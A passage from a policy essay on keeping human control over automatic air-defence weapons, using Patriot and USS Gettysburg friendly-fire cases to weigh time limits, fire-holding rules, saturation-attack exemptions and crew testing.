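| Automatic fire only in hours when a fifth of the flights pass | 1,000 days |
| Both | 1,266 days |

Limiting the hours helps far more than the veto here. A cap on the number of engagements would also help, by forcing a pause after the first launch. On Gettysburg, such a pause might have protected the crew of the second Super Hornet, but it could also have left the carrier exposed to a second missile.

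Bode and Watts object to this approach because they think control matters most at the moment of use, when circumstances may no longer match the plan. The Gettysburg case supports their objection, because commanders changed the jets' mission that night and the cruiser's captain learned of it late. An enemy who discovers the quiet hours can also attack outside them. Defenders of advance limits can reply that limits may also expire or change. A two-hour limit forces somebody to check the flight schedule again after that time, whereas an operator with a veto never has to check it. But this works only if the commander who sets the limit hears about changes promptly.

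### Holding fire when identification is in doubt

A weapon could also fire by default at targets it identifies clearly and wait for approval when the evidence conflicts. The directive similarly requires a weapon to stop or ask the operator before continuing if it cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended.

The laws of war offer a partial precedent. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, an attacker who is unsure whether a normally civilian object is serving a military purpose must presume that it isn't. An attacker must also cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The presumption concerns how somebody is using a known object, so applying it to an unidentified dot on a radar screen would extend it. The presumption also would not protect a friendly military jet. Some important military powers,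 including the United States, have not ratified the protocol.

Holding fire only in doubtful cases does much less harm than requiring consent for every proposal. Suppose 10 proposals in 1,000 are wrong, and the system marks 100 as doubtful, including 8 of the wrong ones. The doubtful group then contains 92 real threats and 8 mistakes, so holding fire is the better default if a wrong engagement does more than 11.5 times as much harm as a missed threat. For the other 900 proposals, a wrong engagement would have to do more than 449 times as much harm. An army defending an airport might reasonably hold fire on the doubtful group and leave the rest automatic.

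The rule does not help when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong classification. Designers can partly solve this by triggering the hold with facts from outside the classification software, such as a nearby air route, a recent IFF fault or a friendly patrol due to return. For the battery that shot down the Tornado, the missing Mode 1 codes could have triggered the hold.

An enemy could exploit the rule by flying along an airway or imitating a civil IFF code. Hesitating to fire can also get people killed, as it may have on USS Stark, which did not fire at its attacker.

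The best answer is a temporary hold. The weapon would wait until the last moment at which an interceptor could still succeed, while the crew repeated the IFF query or called another unit. The RAF's board of inquiry thought a delay would probably have led Patriot to relabel the Tornado as its path changed. But the system still needs a default in case time runs out and the doubt remains. Choosing it requires judging which mistake is worse, and a commander can judge that better beforehand than an operator can during the countdown.

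### Accepting supervised autonomy in a mass attack

The exemption in the American directive reflects another view, that in a saturation attack a weapon should fire by default and the human should intervene where they can. The Cipher Brief's commentary on Ukraine defends it, arguing that insisting on approval would lead to more deaths. Hawley criticizes Patriot's automatic mode but also sees no practical alternative to automated support against the fastest threats.

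A simple calculation supports this view when the raid is fast and the airspace is otherwise empty. Suppose 12 missiles arrive at random intervals within a minute, and one operator needs 10 seconds to review each. Under the earlier model, the operator would review four, so a weapon that required consent would leave the other eight unengaged. If the weapon fired by default and one proposal in a hundred were wrong, the expected number of wrong engagements would be 0.12.

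Friendly aircraft are often in the air during raids. Patriot was guarding troops against ballistic missiles when it destroyed the Tornado and the F/A-18, and Gettysburg was defending its group against Houthi attacks while the group's own jets were landing. The proportion of mistakes may therefore rise just when supervision is thinnest. The exception can also grow, as it did between the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive. An army with too few operators may describe an attack as too fast for human review when it is only too large for its staff.

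Supporters can accept these points and still defend a narrower exception. Automatic mode could end after ten minutes unless an officer renewed it, so that it did not outlast the raid. Its use could depend on the target's measured arrival time rather than a commander's description of the attack. Air traffic planners could also keep returning aircraft out of a marked zone, although that is hard to guarantee for a jet that is damaged or short of fuel.

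### Testing crews on wrong engagements before fielding

All of these proposals depend on figures that armed forces don't appear to publish, especially how often a crew stops a wrong engagement. The directive requires weapons to perform well under realistic conditions, and the UN draft calls for realistic simulations. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation in the September debate wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat. But a test can show that a missile hits its target without showing whether the crew can cancel the launch. Hawley and Mares wanted crews to train for unfamiliar situations, and a fielding test would apply the same idea to deciding whether to use the weapon at all.

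In such a test, ordinary crews rather than the contractor's experts would sit at real consoles and supervise a mix of correct engagements and planted wrong ones. The testers would record what share of the wrong engagements the crews cancelled before the window closed, and what share of the correct ones they cancelled. They would then repeat the exercise with shorter windows and a faster tempo.

Testing windows of 5, 10, 20 and 40 seconds at tempos of 1, 6 and 12 proposals a minute gives 12 combinations. Estimating the share of wrong engagements cancelled to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 96 planted errors per combination. If one proposal in a hundred is wrong, each combination needs 9,600 proposals, and the full test takes 800 hours, or 20 hours each for 40 crews. The actual total would be somewhat larger, because results from the same crew tend to be similar.

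Planting an error in every tenth proposal would cut the 800 hours to 80, but the prevalence effect would then make the crews look better than they are. Testers could run most combinations at the higher rate of planted errors and repeat a few at the lower one to measure the difference.

The results make sense only with both columns. In this invented example, both crews perform equally well with a 20-second window and then try a 5-second one.

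| | Wrong engagements cancelled | Correct engagements cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Either crew, 20 seconds | 80% | 5% |
| Crew A, 5 seconds | 56% | 1% |
| Crew B, 5 seconds | 56% | 5% |

A test that counted only wrong engagements would rate the crews equal at 5 seconds. But crew A has become more cautious and still tells right proposals from wrong ones about as well as before (a d′ of about 2.5), while crew B has become worse at telling them apart (a d′ of about 1.8). If one proposal in a hundred is wrong, crew A's veto does more good than harm as long as a wrong engagement is at least 1.8 times as bad as a missed threat. For crew B, it must be at least 8.8 times as bad. Crew B needs more time or better information, which an order to be more decisive would not provide.

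The value of the test depends largely on which errors are planted. Obvious errors, such as an airliner that the screen labels as an airliner, would produce inflated scores. Useful ones would resemble known cases, such as a jet descending towards its base with a dead IFF set, a missile track with no object behind it, or a second friendly aircraft just behind the first. Hawley and Mares warned that the next war will produce different mistakes. One way to find them is to connect the weapon's software to a live radar in peacetime, with the launchers disconnected, and collect the ordinary flights that it classifies as threats.

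Testers should also measure the time after a launch between the first warning that the target is friendly and an order that stops the next shot. The battle watch captain in the Truman strike group gave no such order for almost five minutes, a weakness that practice with a cancel button would not have revealed.

A demanding test need not keep a useful weapon away from troops under attack, though armies might object that it would. If the test gave a result for each window and tempo, an army could field the weapon for the conditions its crews can handle and restrict its automatic mode elsewhere. Getting anyone to act on a bad result is harder. After Patriot's 2006 user test, the people who wanted the new software released mostly ignored the evaluators' warnings. A fielding test would need a pass mark set before the results came in, and an official outside the programme with the power to enforce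 it.
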